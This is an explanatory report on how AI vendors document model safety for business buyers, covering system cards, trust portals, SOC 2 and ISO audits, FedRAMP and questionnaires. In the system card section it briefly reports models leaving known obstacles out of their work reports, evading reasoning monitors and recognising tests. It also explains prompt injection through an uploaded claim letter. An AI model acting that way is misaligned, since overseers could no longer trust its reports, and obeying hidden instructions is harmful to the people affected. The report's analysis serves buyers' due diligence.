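# Private safety documentation for enterprise customers and public model cards

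## Model cards, system cards and the documents a business customer receives

Safety documentation for an AI model is the developer's written account of how it built and tested the model and where the model fails. For large language models, the programs that generate text in services such as ChatGPT, developers publish part of this account and share part only with customers. Enterprise vendors, which sell models mainly to businesses and governments, answer many of their buyers' questions through web portals, audit reports, questionnaires and contracts, which together make up the vendor's private channel. The buyer must often first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids it to pass the documents on.

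### From the model card to the system card

Public model cards go back to a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google. At the time, developers often released a trained model without saying what it was for or on whom they had tested it. The paper proposed a card of a page or two under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance (the age of the people in a photograph, say), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It called for results split by group, because a good average can hide a bad score for some people. Its sample card for a smile detector showed that when the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

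A card of that size works for a program with one job, but a large language model has many, and what its users experience also depends on the filters, instructions and tools that the company adds. Developers therefore began to document the whole system. Meta used the name "system card" in early 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI used it that spring for its image generator DALL·E 2 and in March 2023 for GPT-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two configurations. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, a difference that a card about the model alone would leave out.

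OpenAI's public *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has chapters on training data, safeguards, OpenAI's internal use of the models, and their capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI uses its own scale for dangerous capabilities and rates both models "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity and "High", the level below, for biology and chemistry.

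Some of the findings are unflattering. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's part-by-part commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's admission that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also saw the models become easier to jailbreak (to talk into answers it had trained them to refuse) and had to adjust their refusals. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

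OpenAI writes its system cards about its own products, which raises the question of how far readers can rely on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private group. thezvi raises a harder problem. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may be worse even if test scores hold steady from one version to the next.

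Developers still publish short cards as well as these long reports. Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* (2026), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, opens with the model's size and purpose, a contact and a licence, and it includes commands that an engineer can copy to run the model. The September card for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, has seventy pages before its chapter on catastrophic risks.

### Two meanings of "safe"

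A buyer who asks whether a model is safe may mean the security of systems and data, or the model's behaviour, which is what it writes or does with what people give it. A vendor can do very well on one and badly on the other. If a health insurer wants a model to summarise claim files for its staff, the security question is who else can read the files that pass through the model. An engineer can answer that by inspecting access rights, encryption and logs. The behaviour question is how often a summary leaves out or invents something that would change the decision on a claim. To answer that, somebody has to run the model on real files and check the summaries against them.

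Vendors' own pages tend to mix information about model safety with information about data security. Cohere's *Industry-leading AI security and data protection* covers simulated attacks, checks on the origin of training data and benchmark tests of the models under the heading "Secure model development". The same page later describes yearly penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems, and a SOC 2 audit, an accountant's examination of a service company's security controls. AI21 Labs' *Jamba*, the public documentation for that company's models, lists SOC 2 and three ISO certificates, which concern information security. Shortly afterwards, it says that Jamba's answers are sometimes inconsistent or contradictory, that it tends to amplify the biases in its training data, and that its responses are hard to predict without further training. The certificates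 are real evidence about who can access a customer's data, but they have no bearing on the model's biases.

The most important overlap between security and model behaviour is prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read. A claimant could add a line to an uploaded letter that tells the model to recommend payment or to copy out another patient's file. The harm is a security breach, but the weakness is in the model's behaviour, because the model cannot reliably tell the insurer's instructions from the claimant's text. Specialists who test only the vendor's servers would not find it. OpenAI treats prompt injection as a matter of model robustness, alongside jailbreaks, in its GPT-6 Astra card.

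Private deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own servers or private cloud, improves confidentiality but not accuracy. Cohere promises that in such a setup it has no access to the customer's computing infrastructure or data, and AI21 Labs offered "zero data visibility for the model vendor". Under these terms, the vendor's staff can't read an insurer's claim files. However, the model will invent a diagnosis as often on the insurer's machines as on the vendor's, and the vendor can no longer notice when it does.

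### Cohere and AI21 Labs

Cohere, a Toronto company, sells language models and related software to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data, under the slogan of "sovereign AI". Its main platform, North, uses AI agents to do a customer's office tasks, and it also sells tools for search, transcription and translation. In a press release of 29 October, Cohere (2026) counted 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier, including the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada and Fujitsu. The release also announced a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, with the Canadian government among the investors. On 20 May, Cohere (2026) released Command A+, its most capable model at the time, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, run and alter it. It is a mid-ranking model. The Decoder's *Cohere open sources its strongest model yet* reported that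 it scored about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on a composite of benchmark tests. Cohere has also released smaller specialised models, such as *North Mini Code* for programming and Rerank 5 for ordering search results. The company is also buying other firms. The Decoder described the German developer Aleph Alpha as already acquired, but in November BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) reported that the merger was still in its final stages. The same article reported that Cohere had more than 800 employees. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reported that the combined firm will keep the name Cohere after the merger and have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto.

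AI21 Labs, founded in Israel in 2017 by Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen, spent years selling its own language models, first Jurassic and then Jamba, to companies that worried about errors and leaks. It gave that up on 18 May 2026. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that the company was cutting its staff from about 180 to around 70, and that takeover talks with the cloud company Nebius had ended in a commercial partnership instead. Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* quoted AI21's explanation that the models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". AI21 kept Maestro, a system that looks for the best combination of models and tools for a customer's AI agents, but by autumn Maestro was no longer its main product. Globes' *AI21 Labs on track at last?* reported that Shashua had left, and that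 the two remaining founders now take open language models, some of them Nvidia's, and train them further on a customer's own information and procedures. A customer of this service needs two sets of documents, one from the original model's developer and one from AI21 on what the further training changed.

Enterprise vendors vary in how open they are. AI21 Labs, Writer and IBM led the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on public disclosure, while Cohere declined to take part.

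### A purchase from first contact to updates

The order of events varies from buyer to buyer, but the health insurer's project team would typically start by reading the product pages and the model card, asking for a demonstration and receiving a sales presentation. At this point, the model card is the only document the team has that describes the model's behaviour in any detail.

Next, the insurer's security staff open the vendor's trust portal, or trust centre, a web page with the vendor's certificates and policies. AI21 linked to its portal from the Jamba documentation. Some documents on a portal are free to download. Others require a request form, and the insurer is usually asked to sign the NDA. Once it has signed, it can read the full SOC 2 report and often a summary of the latest penetration test, both of which cover the vendor's systems.

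The insurer then sends the vendor a security questionnaire to complete. This is the insurer's first chance to ask its own questions in writing, including what the vendor tested the model for, in which languages, and with what error rates. Whether the form includes these questions about the model depends on who drafted it, and security departments often reuse forms they wrote for ordinary software.

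While the paperwork circulates, the project team may test the model on a few hundred old claim files, comparing its summaries with the originals and counting omissions and invented details. The resulting internal evaluation report comes closest of all the documents to answering the insurer's question about the model's behaviour, because it covers this model on the insurer's own files. The report normally stays in the insurer's records, so outsiders will not find out if the trial was small or the files were easy.

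The customer then receives the contract, which usually consists of a main services agreement, a data processing agreement on how the vendor handles personal data, and a usage policy that limits what the customer may do. AI21 Labs, for example, required users of Jamba to comply with its terms of service and usage guidelines, and asked them to check the guidelines periodically for changes.

After signing a contract, a customer keeps receiving release notes, notices that a version is about to be withdrawn, and a new audit report, usually every year. Versions can change quickly. AI21 released Jamba Large 1.6 in March 2025 and set its deprecation date at 3 August, about five months later. Customers who requested `jamba-mini` got whichever version AI21 currently assigned to that name, so the company advised customers to use dated names. An evaluation report on one version is weak evidence about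 the next, and a customer using an undated name may not notice that the model has changed and needs a new trial.

Cohere also offers its models on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. For customers who buy through these platforms, the cloud company's own certificates cover the security of the hosting. Like Cohere's, these certificates give the insurer little information about the model's summaries.

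### Four readers

As the customer, the insurer sees the most. It has access to all public material, anything disclosed under the NDA, the questionnaire answers, the contract and the results of its own trial. It may not be free to repeat what it learns about the model under the NDA.

An outside researcher, at a university or a testing organisation, starts from the public documents. The companies behind Command A+ and Jamba have also published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so a researcher can download and test either model without anyone's permission. Cohere (2026) puts the minimum hardware for Command A+ at one or two high-end Nvidia chips, which is within reach of many university departments. A researcher can use the weights to measure how the model behaves now, but not to find out which tests the company ran before release, or what it found and chose to fix.

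A regulator, such as a data protection authority or an insurance supervisor, can sometimes compel the vendor or the insurer to hand over documents that neither would publish, but it has to know that the documents exist.

In this example, the customer's use of the model affects the claimant whose file the insurer's staff read in summary. She has no contract with the vendor and may not know that a language model was involved, let alone which one. AI21 Labs described the safe use of Jamba as "a partnership and collaboration between AI21 and our customers", which does not include her. If the summary omits the one test result that supports her claim, she sees only the refusal letter. Any evidence of how often summaries omit such results is in the insurer's evaluation report.

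## Trust portals and audit reports

Software companies created trust portals to spare their staff from answering the same request for a certificate from every new customer. These portals existed before companies began selling language models, and AI vendors adopted the format with few changes. A health insurer's security team will find its way around Cohere's portal quickly, but colleagues who want to know whether the model's summaries are accurate will find much less information there.

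### Cohere's portal, item by item

In late October 2026, Cohere's portal displayed seven badges at the top. Four stand for audits or certificates: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme for basic security. The other three stand for the European Union's GDPR, California's CCPA and the United States' HIPAA, privacy laws that Cohere has to obey where they apply, with or without a badge.

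Anyone can read most of Cohere's portal without an account. Besides the badges, visitors can see which outside companies handle data for Cohere, including Google Cloud, which hosts its service. They can also read a long list of controls and answers to common questions.

Cohere also lists documents there: its ISO certificates, two Cyber Essentials certificates, two penetration-test reports, rules for outside security researchers, its data commitments to business customers, and answers about the EU AI Act. It states no conditions for these on the page, but two other documents require an NDA. Customers have to request the SOC 2 report and sign a mutual NDA, and they have to write to the company and sign an NDA to get the data processing agreement. Secrecy is easier to understand for the audit report, which could help an attacker, than for a contract that Cohere wrote for its customers in general.

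A HIPAA badge may not cover all of a vendor's products. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, requires a company that handles patient records for an insurer to sign a business associate agreement. Cohere may sign one when it develops a custom model for a customer, after reviewing the planned use, but the agreement does not cover its hosted products. Cohere tells enterprise customers not to send health information through its hosted service. A note beside its HIPAA badge directs readers to the answer explaining these limits.

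Most of the page is a list of 49 controls under eleven headings. These controls are the rules and procedures Cohere uses to try to prevent or detect failures.

| Heading on the portal | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational management | 11 | A code of conduct for staff |
| Change management | 6 | Tests of software changes before they go live |
| Access security | 6 | A unique ID for each person with access to sensitive systems |
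| Communications | 6 | A published privacy policy |
| Availability | 5 | A yearly trial of restoring data from backups |
| Risk assessment | 5 | A yearly review of suppliers |
| Confidentiality | 3 | Deletion of customer data on request |
| Vulnerability management | 2 | A yearly penetration test by an outside firm |
| Incident response | 2 | A plan for handling security incidents |
| Network security | 2 | Automatic alerts about possible security events |
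| Physical security | 1 | A security policy for the company's facilities |

None of the 49 controls covers what a model writes. The closest is the control on software changes, since a new version of a model might count as one. But Cohere could meet that control by checking that the new version runs and answers requests. The list doesn't commit Cohere to measuring invented facts, bias or resistance to instructions hidden in a document.

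The portal describes each control in a sentence or two. According to the portal, Secureframe, which sells compliance software, monitors the controls continuously, but a visitor can't verify this there. The evidence is in the SOC 2 report.

### How a SOC 2 report is made

In a SOC 2 report, the company under audit describes its system and states that the description is accurate, and an accounting firm examines both and adds its opinion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, sets the rules. Few people outside purchasing and security departments see a finished report, but METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, has put its own on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is about forty pages long and has most of the parts a Cohere customer would find after signing the NDA.

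The company first chooses what the audit will cover. METR chose the platform on which it runs its automated tests of models, including the stored results and the service that connects to the models, and excluded the areas where its developers experiment. It also chose to be audited only on security, one of the AICPA's five categories of criteria. The others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI's report covers every category except processing integrity, which is about whether a system handles data completely and accurately. That category is the closest to the insurer's question about summaries. Even there, an auditor measures the system against the company's own objectives, so a vendor that has promised no particular level of accuracy is unlikely to fail.

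METR's description covers the people, software and procedures behind the platform. For example, METR gives itself three days to remove a departing employee's access and three days to install a critical security patch. Cohere's portal includes the same control for departing staff but gives no deadline. Details like these are much of what a customer gains by signing an NDA.

The report then lists the AICPA's criteria with METR's controls under each. The first criteria cover how the organisation is run, including its integrity, the independence of its board and the competence of its staff. METR lists background checks and yearly performance evaluations here, and the same criteria would explain why Cohere's security portal includes an organisational chart and performance reviews. One control can appear under several criteria, and METR's yearly self-assessment of its controls appears under at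 least five, so a long list is a poor measure of how thorough a company's security is.

In an opinion signed on 16 December 2025, the auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR had described its platform fairly and designed its controls suitably as of 1 August. The opinion holds only if METR's controls worked on that date and Amazon, which hosts the platform, carried out its own. Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's controls. The report lists no METR control for the criteria on physical protection of the servers and assigns that job to Amazon, so a customer who wants to check it needs Amazon's own audit report.

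METR's report is a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. If a company promises to close departing employees' accounts within three days, a Type 1 auditor checks that the rule exists and is suitable for its purpose. A Type 2 auditor also samples the employees who left during the period and checks when each account was closed. If two of twenty-five accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor records an exception, and management usually adds an explanation.

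An auditor can give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions. If the failures are serious, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which identifies the criteria the company missed, or in the worst case an adverse one. The insurer's staff will learn more from the test results than from the opinion, because a report with a clean opinion may still list several exceptions that matter to them.

Type 2 reports also go out of date. OpenAI's current one covers July 2025 to June 2026, so a customer who reads it in December learns nothing from it about the previous five months. Vendors often fill such gaps with a letter from their own management that no auditor has checked.

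Insight Assurance restricted its report to METR, METR's users and business partners (including prospective ones), those firms' advisers, and regulators who understand this kind of audit. The auditor uses this restriction to warn everyone else not to rely on the report, but METR still published it. The duty to keep a report secret comes from the NDA, which the audited company chooses to require, so a vendor that keeps its SOC 2 report private can't hold its auditor solely responsible for that decision.

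METR measures how AI models behave, and it describes the platform as producing assessments of their capabilities. Its auditor examined the design of controls such as access rights, encryption and staff training, but did not check whether METR's scores were right. A vendor's SOC 2 report also leaves out this kind of check, so a customer should not expect to find error rates in it.

### SOC 3, ISO 27001 and penetration tests

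A company that wants a report anyone can read can ask its auditor for a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion, management's statement and a short description of the system. It is less useful to the insurer because it omits the detailed controls and test results, including any exceptions. SOC 3 is not among the badges on Cohere's portal or the accreditations that OpenAI displays.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has a system for identifying its security risks, choosing measures against them and checking that the measures work. An outside certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks in between. The certificate is a page or two long and contains no test results, so its most useful part is the scope line, which states what the certification covers. Anyone can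 view OpenAI's certificate in its *Trust Portal*. Its scope is the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so it is no evidence about a private ChatGPT account. OpenAI also lists a "statement of applicability", which gives a certified company's reasons for adopting or omitting each of the standard's security measures.

Penetration tests are more direct evidence than either, because the testers try to break in. Cohere commits to tracking critical and high-risk findings from its yearly test until it has resolved them. Its portal lists two reports, one on its web application and one on its API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the models. A penetration test report normally covers what the testers attacked, when, and what they found, ranked by severity. Many vendors share only a summary, written after they have fixed the worst faults.

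The testers attack only the targets they have agreed on with the vendor. On an API, they would typically try to reach one customer's data using another customer's key. They may or may not test prompt injection, and a title such as "API Penetration Test Results" does not show whether they did. The insurer should ask for the scope before treating the report as a test of the model.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate shows about a model

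ISO 42001 is the certificate on Cohere's portal that is easiest to mistake for an evaluation of a model, because it is a standard for AI. Published in 2023, it applies the approach of ISO 27001 to managing AI systems. A company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keep records, and review all of this regularly. The certification body checks the company's management against these requirements.

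The certificate therefore shows that an outside auditor found such a management system in place at the time of the audit, within the scope stated on the certificate. It does not show that any particular model passed a test. The standard sets no maximum error rate, prescribes no benchmark, lists no requests that a model must refuse, and does not entitle customers to see the company's risk assessments.

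Suppose a vendor finds that its model omits an important test result from 3% of medical summaries. It records the risk, decides that its customers' staff will catch the omissions, and assigns a manager to review the decision in a year. The vendor could well keep its certificate, and a competitor whose model made a tenth as many omissions would hold the same one.

ISO 42001 certifications can also differ in scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broad system that covers the company's consumer and business products and its models, but another company could certify a single product. The badge on Cohere's portal shows only the name of the standard, so the insurer needs the certificate to see which activities the certification covers.

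The certificate does help the insurer's project team. A certified company should have written risk and impact assessments for its AI systems, so the team can ask for them by name. If the vendor refuses, the team at least knows which records it hasn't seen.

### OpenAI's public cards and private audit reports

Developers that publish long system cards also share some documentation privately. Only authenticated users of OpenAI's trust portal can open the company's 2026 SOC 2 report. The portal also has an entry on model behaviour, which describes OpenAI's research on detecting misbehaviour in reasoning models and directs readers to a public blog post.

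Some information about scope is also public. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products each audit covers in a table updated on 28 July. A buyer can check there that the audits cover ChatGPT Business before asking for any report.

A report's confidentiality terms can still apply when another company shares it. Salesforce offers OpenAI's report on its own compliance site. Under the terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, anyone who views the document agrees to OpenAI's confidentiality terms for themselves and their employer, and must have the authority to do so. A junior analyst at the insurer could bind the whole company by viewing the report, or break the terms by lacking that authority.

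OpenAI divides its documents largely by subject. It publishes those about model behaviour and keeps those about the security of its systems behind a login. Cohere restricts its SOC 2 report in much the same way, so any difference in openness between the two companies must be in what they publish about their models.

### Who checks the auditors

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Financial audits work the same way, and both rely on professional rules on independence and on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. Auditors still have an incentive to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose a client. They are also under pressure to work quickly when a young company needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale.

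Compliance-automation firms sell software that collects evidence from a company's systems, helps draft its policies and tracks its controls. Cohere uses Secureframe, and METR lists another such product, Vanta. The software can check daily the settings that an auditor would sample once a year, which is an improvement. The danger is that an auditor will rely on the software's output without testing it, or depend on the software firm for clients.

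In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the compliance-automation start-up of that name produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved whatever they received. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, described the anonymous author as a former client. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations cover ISO 27001 as well as SOC 2. Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million. The Tech reported in April that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had quietly dropped it, and a newsletter from the business magazine Inc. named three clients that were moving to rival platforms.

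Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. This is partly plausible, because companies that use the same cloud services need much the same controls, and auditors reuse wording. METR's report, for instance, refers to an examination "throughout the period August 1, 2025", a single day, which looks like wording left over from a Type 2 template. Identical lists of controls would therefore be weak evidence against Delve, but identical test results from companies with different staff and systems would be very hard to explain.

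The AICPA wants peer reviewers to check whether the same risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or testing procedures recur across a firm's SOC 2 work, the Journal of Accountancy reported. If reviewers find that a firm relied too heavily on compliance tools and fell short of professional standards, they will probably classify the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to let outsiders review its finished audits. In April 2026, the journal also warned auditors that business deals with the makers of these tools can put pressure on their judgement or give them a financial interest in the arrangement. KPMG, which has its own interest as a large audit firm, advises companies to check for such ties before hiring an auditor.

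No one knows how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that such practices are not the norm but says there is no way to tell. Confidentiality makes the question harder to answer. The insurer can read Cohere's report under its NDA but can't publish it for others to compare with reports on other vendors. Peer reviewers see only a selection of one firm's work.

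The insurer can still check whether the audit firm has a licence and a recent peer review, and whether the sampled tests fit the vendor's size. The Mondaq commentary adds that a claim of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make a reader curious. These checks are worthwhile because, as IANS points out, the companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable for it.

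### Cohere's US government authorisation

FedRAMP, the US government's audit system for cloud services, sets the security requirements for those that federal agencies use. Its strictest level, High, is for data whose loss could do severe harm. On 12 May 2026, Cohere announced that it had achieved FedRAMP High authorisation through Second Front Systems, whose Game Warden platform hosts other firms' software for government use. Second Front had obtained its own High authorisation in August 2025.

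A vendor that runs its software on Game Warden inherits the platform's security controls, so Cohere did not have to build a separate compliance environment or find a government agency to sponsor it. Cohere reported that the process took under 90 days, instead of the years that the traditional route can take. It also called itself the first independent language-model company to reach the High level "on its own terms", although it inherited its authorisation. Second Front's *2F Game Warden for FedRAMP Solution Brief* (2026) lists inheriting an authorisation and owning one as separate options. Only owning one gives the vendor its own entry in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public list of services.

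In a July announcement of a deal with Carahsoft, a distributor to government, Cohere (2026) still described its status as "through Second Front Systems". The authorisation may not cover everything Cohere sells. In May, the company offered agencies its text-generation and search models and described North as "coming soon". By July, it described its "end-to-end agentic solutions" as authorised. An agency that wants North should check that the authorisation covers the version it is buying.

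A FedRAMP authorisation file contains security information about a service and how the provider maintains it. For the Low and Moderate levels, FedRAMP has traditionally kept these files in a government repository. To read one, an official needs a government or military email address and must submit a request form. Under the older guidance in FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, readers also had to promise not to disclose the contents outside their agency, or to colleagues without a need to know.

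At FedRAMP's High level, providers have always held the files themselves and restricted access to those with a need to know. They have until 1 August 2027 to move the files to trust centres that meet FedRAMP's technical rules, so the government is adopting a version of the vendors' own portals. A provider may refuse a request from an agency it does not want to do business with, as long as it notifies FedRAMP.

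Because Cohere's authorisation is inherited, an agency would presumably have to request Second Front's file on the platform, along with whatever Cohere has added about its own software. FedRAMP's access procedure is for federal agencies, so a private insurer or a university researcher would have to ask the companies directly, and the companies could refuse.

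## Security questionnaires and other buyer requests

Certificates and audit reports cover subjects that auditors and standards bodies chose. A buyer with other questions can send the vendor a security questionnaire to fill in, usually a spreadsheet or web form. The buyer writes the questions or uses a standard form. Outsiders rarely see the answers, although some vendors publish their answers to the standard forms.

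### How a vendor answers

The *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, is an example of a buyer's own form. It has boxes for yes, no and "not applicable", a space for comments and a column for ACLU staff. Early in the form, the ACLU asks whether the product has a model card, system card or similar document, and requests copies. Vendors return the form to the ACLU's working group on generative AI, whose members are more likely than a general purchasing team to know what to look for in a system card.

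A vendor's salesperson typically passes the form to the security team. Because most buyers ask similar questions, the team keeps a library of approved answers to copy from and sends only unfamiliar questions to engineers or lawyers. Some vendors complete a standard form once for all buyers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers its completed form for download. Zoom's *Shared Assessments Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire* covers the company's webinar, phone, meeting and chat products with a single set of answers.

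Reusing stored answers saves time and keeps responses consistent, but a stored answer describes the company as it was when someone approved the wording. This matters little for a password rule but more for a claim about a model, because the vendor may have replaced the model since.

Vendors typically attach a SOC 2 report, certificates and policies to support their answers. Wolfia, which sells software for answering questionnaires, lists the evidence reviewers expect on AI risk in *What AI risk assessments do you perform*. The list includes the vendor's procedure, a completed assessment of one AI feature with sensitive details removed, and the policy that names who signs off. A buyer should press hardest for the completed assessment, since a vendor can have a procedure and a policy without ever using them.

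The buyer's analyst then has to judge the answers. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*, a guide for companies that manage suppliers with its software, warns that the standard templates do not contain the correct answers and that the buyer must decide what they are. Most security analysts can judge an answer about encryption, but an answer about bias testing is harder to judge because the analyst has to know what a good test looks like.

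### Standard forms

One of the main security questionnaires is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). The alliance is a nonprofit that sets security guidance for cloud computing. The CAIQ has 283 yes-or-no questions on 207 controls in 17 areas, according to the alliance's *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*. Vendors can submit their answers to the alliance's public registry, STAR. *Listings for OpenAI* (2024), a page in that registry, has included a CAIQ for the company's API and its ChatGPT plans for organisations since April 2024.

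Shared Assessments, a membership organisation, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire*, a guide for vendors, puts the full library at 1,855 questions, from which each buyer selects. Published counts for the short version, SIG Lite, range from 126 to 150, partly because Shared Assessments revises the form every year. GLACIS (2026), which publishes its own AI questionnaire, reports that the 2024 SIG added a section on AI risk.

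Banks can also draw on a guide to assessing generative-AI vendors from FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial companies share information about threats. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an anonymous website for vendors, groups FS-ISAC's work with the SIG and condenses the common forms into twenty questions. The first is whether the vendor uses AI, which a bank needs to find out when buying payroll software but already knows when buying from a company that sells language models. Many AI questionnaires seem to be written for companies that have added someone else's model to an existing product, which may be why they contain few questions about the model itself.

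The Cloud Security Alliance covers the model in more detail in the AI-CAIQ, its version of the CAIQ for AI. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reported that the June 2026 edition has 320 questions, tied to 247 controls in 18 areas. The areas include auditing, application security, logging and a new one called Model Security, whose 13 controls cover subjects such as protecting a model's weights. *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question. Vendors have space to justify each answer and add evidence.

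Several of the controls behind the questions concern what a model does:

- The vendor must document its models and check that the documents match the current version.
- It must assess the attacks that each model is open to, and harden the model against them.
- It must check, filter or block harmful inputs and outputs as its policies and the law require.
- It must log what the model writes.

A bank that gets a "yes" on any of these learns that the vendor does the work, but not how the model performed. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to examine a sample of model cards for accuracy, confirm that sampled models went through adversarial testing and bias assessments before release, and check whether the logs help to detect invented facts. It sets no acceptable failure rate for the controls on documentation and attacks, but an auditor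 who did all this would still produce far better evidence than the vendor's yes-or-no answers.

A vendor can earn the alliance's AI badges without such an audit. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched the scheme that October, giving Level 1 to companies that publish their own answers. According to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), Level 2 combines an ISO 42001 certificate with an automated score for the answers. Neither the certificate nor the score requires outside testing of the model, and the score covers only the company's written answers. Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch.

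Security Boulevard also named Anthropic among the companies that had submitted to the AI registry, but *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO 42001 entry and no questionnaire answers. OneShield, a much smaller company that makes software for insurers, has an AI-CAIQ self-assessment in its *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025). Cohere's trust portal does not display a completed CAIQ or SIG, so a bank would have to ask for one or send its own form.

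### Five questions from a bank

A bank that wants a language model to draft replies to customers' letters about fees and loans might ask the vendor these five questions.

| Question | What would answer it | Would a public system card hold the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will you train models on our customers' letters? | Yes or no | Not reliably, because the answer depends on the product and the contract |
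| How much notice will we get before you withdraw this version? | A policy | Rarely |
| Which outside organisations tested the model, and what did they find? | Test results | Often |
| How often does the model obey instructions hidden in a letter? | A test result | Partly |
| How often does a draft reply state the wrong fee? | A test result from the bank's own letters | No |

Only the question about training data can be answered with a simple yes or no. The bank should have that answer repeated in the contract, because a questionnaire answer may not bind the vendor. "Yes, we notify customers" is nearly useless without the number of days' notice and the products the policy covers, since the bank will have to test the replacement before it switches.

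With a good system card, the bank may not need to ask about outside testing. But the outside evaluations in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra cover the model's general behaviour and dangerous capabilities, so the bank may still want to know whether anyone independent has tested the model on financial questions.

A form can produce a true but unhelpful answer, and the clearest case is hidden instructions. A vendor whose model follows half of all hidden instructions in testing can truthfully tick "yes" beside "Do you test for prompt injection?" The bank should ask for the attacks' success rate, the number and kinds of attack, the model version, and whether the vendor's filters were on. A public card may contain some of this information, but it won't cover the bank's own set-up, which affects how much damage an attack can do. For example, a hidden instruction to waive a fee does less harm if an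 employee reads each draft reply than if the software sends replies automatically.

A vendor cannot say in advance how often its model will get a bank's fees wrong, because it does not have the bank's price list or customer letters. It can provide scores on general accuracy tests, which help the bank decide which models to try. If a vendor gives a precise percentage for wrong fees, the bank should ask whose documents the vendor used to measure it.

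### How far a buyer can rely on the answers

Vendors can give an accurate answer to a different question from the one the buyer asked. SqlDBM, which sells database-design software, publishes its stored answers. Asked whether anyone independent has audited its AI, it cites its SOC 2 compliance and the certificates of Amazon's Bedrock service, on which its AI runs. It adds that it plans AI-specific penetration testing, with no date set. A hurried reviewer who sees "SOC 2" might mark the question as passed, even though the AI-specific testing has yet to happen.

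Another small software company, Scope, is more direct. In its public answers to the *SIG Lite 2026* (2026), it marks controls it doesn't yet have as "Not yet" and gives a target date. A reviewer can ask for proof once the date has passed, or limit what data the product receives until then.

Software that drafts questionnaire answers makes it easier for vendors to make false claims. Wolfia's ready-made text on AI risk assessments includes a claim that the vendor's assessments directly led it to ship some features with added safeguards and decline others. A vendor that pastes this in claims a history it may not have. Aguardic's tool reads a buyer's questionnaire and drafts answers to the questions about AI governance. Aguardic says the drafts describe controls that "become live once your workspace is set up". A vendor that sends the draft before finishing the setup would be telling the buyer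 about controls that are not yet running.

These are sales pages, so they show that such answers are available but not how often buyers receive them. Both products can also be used honestly. Wolfia tells vendors to attach evidence, and Aguardic delivers an editable draft with a confidence rating for each answer. The risk is that a vendor skips the editing, which the buyer can't detect from the text alone.

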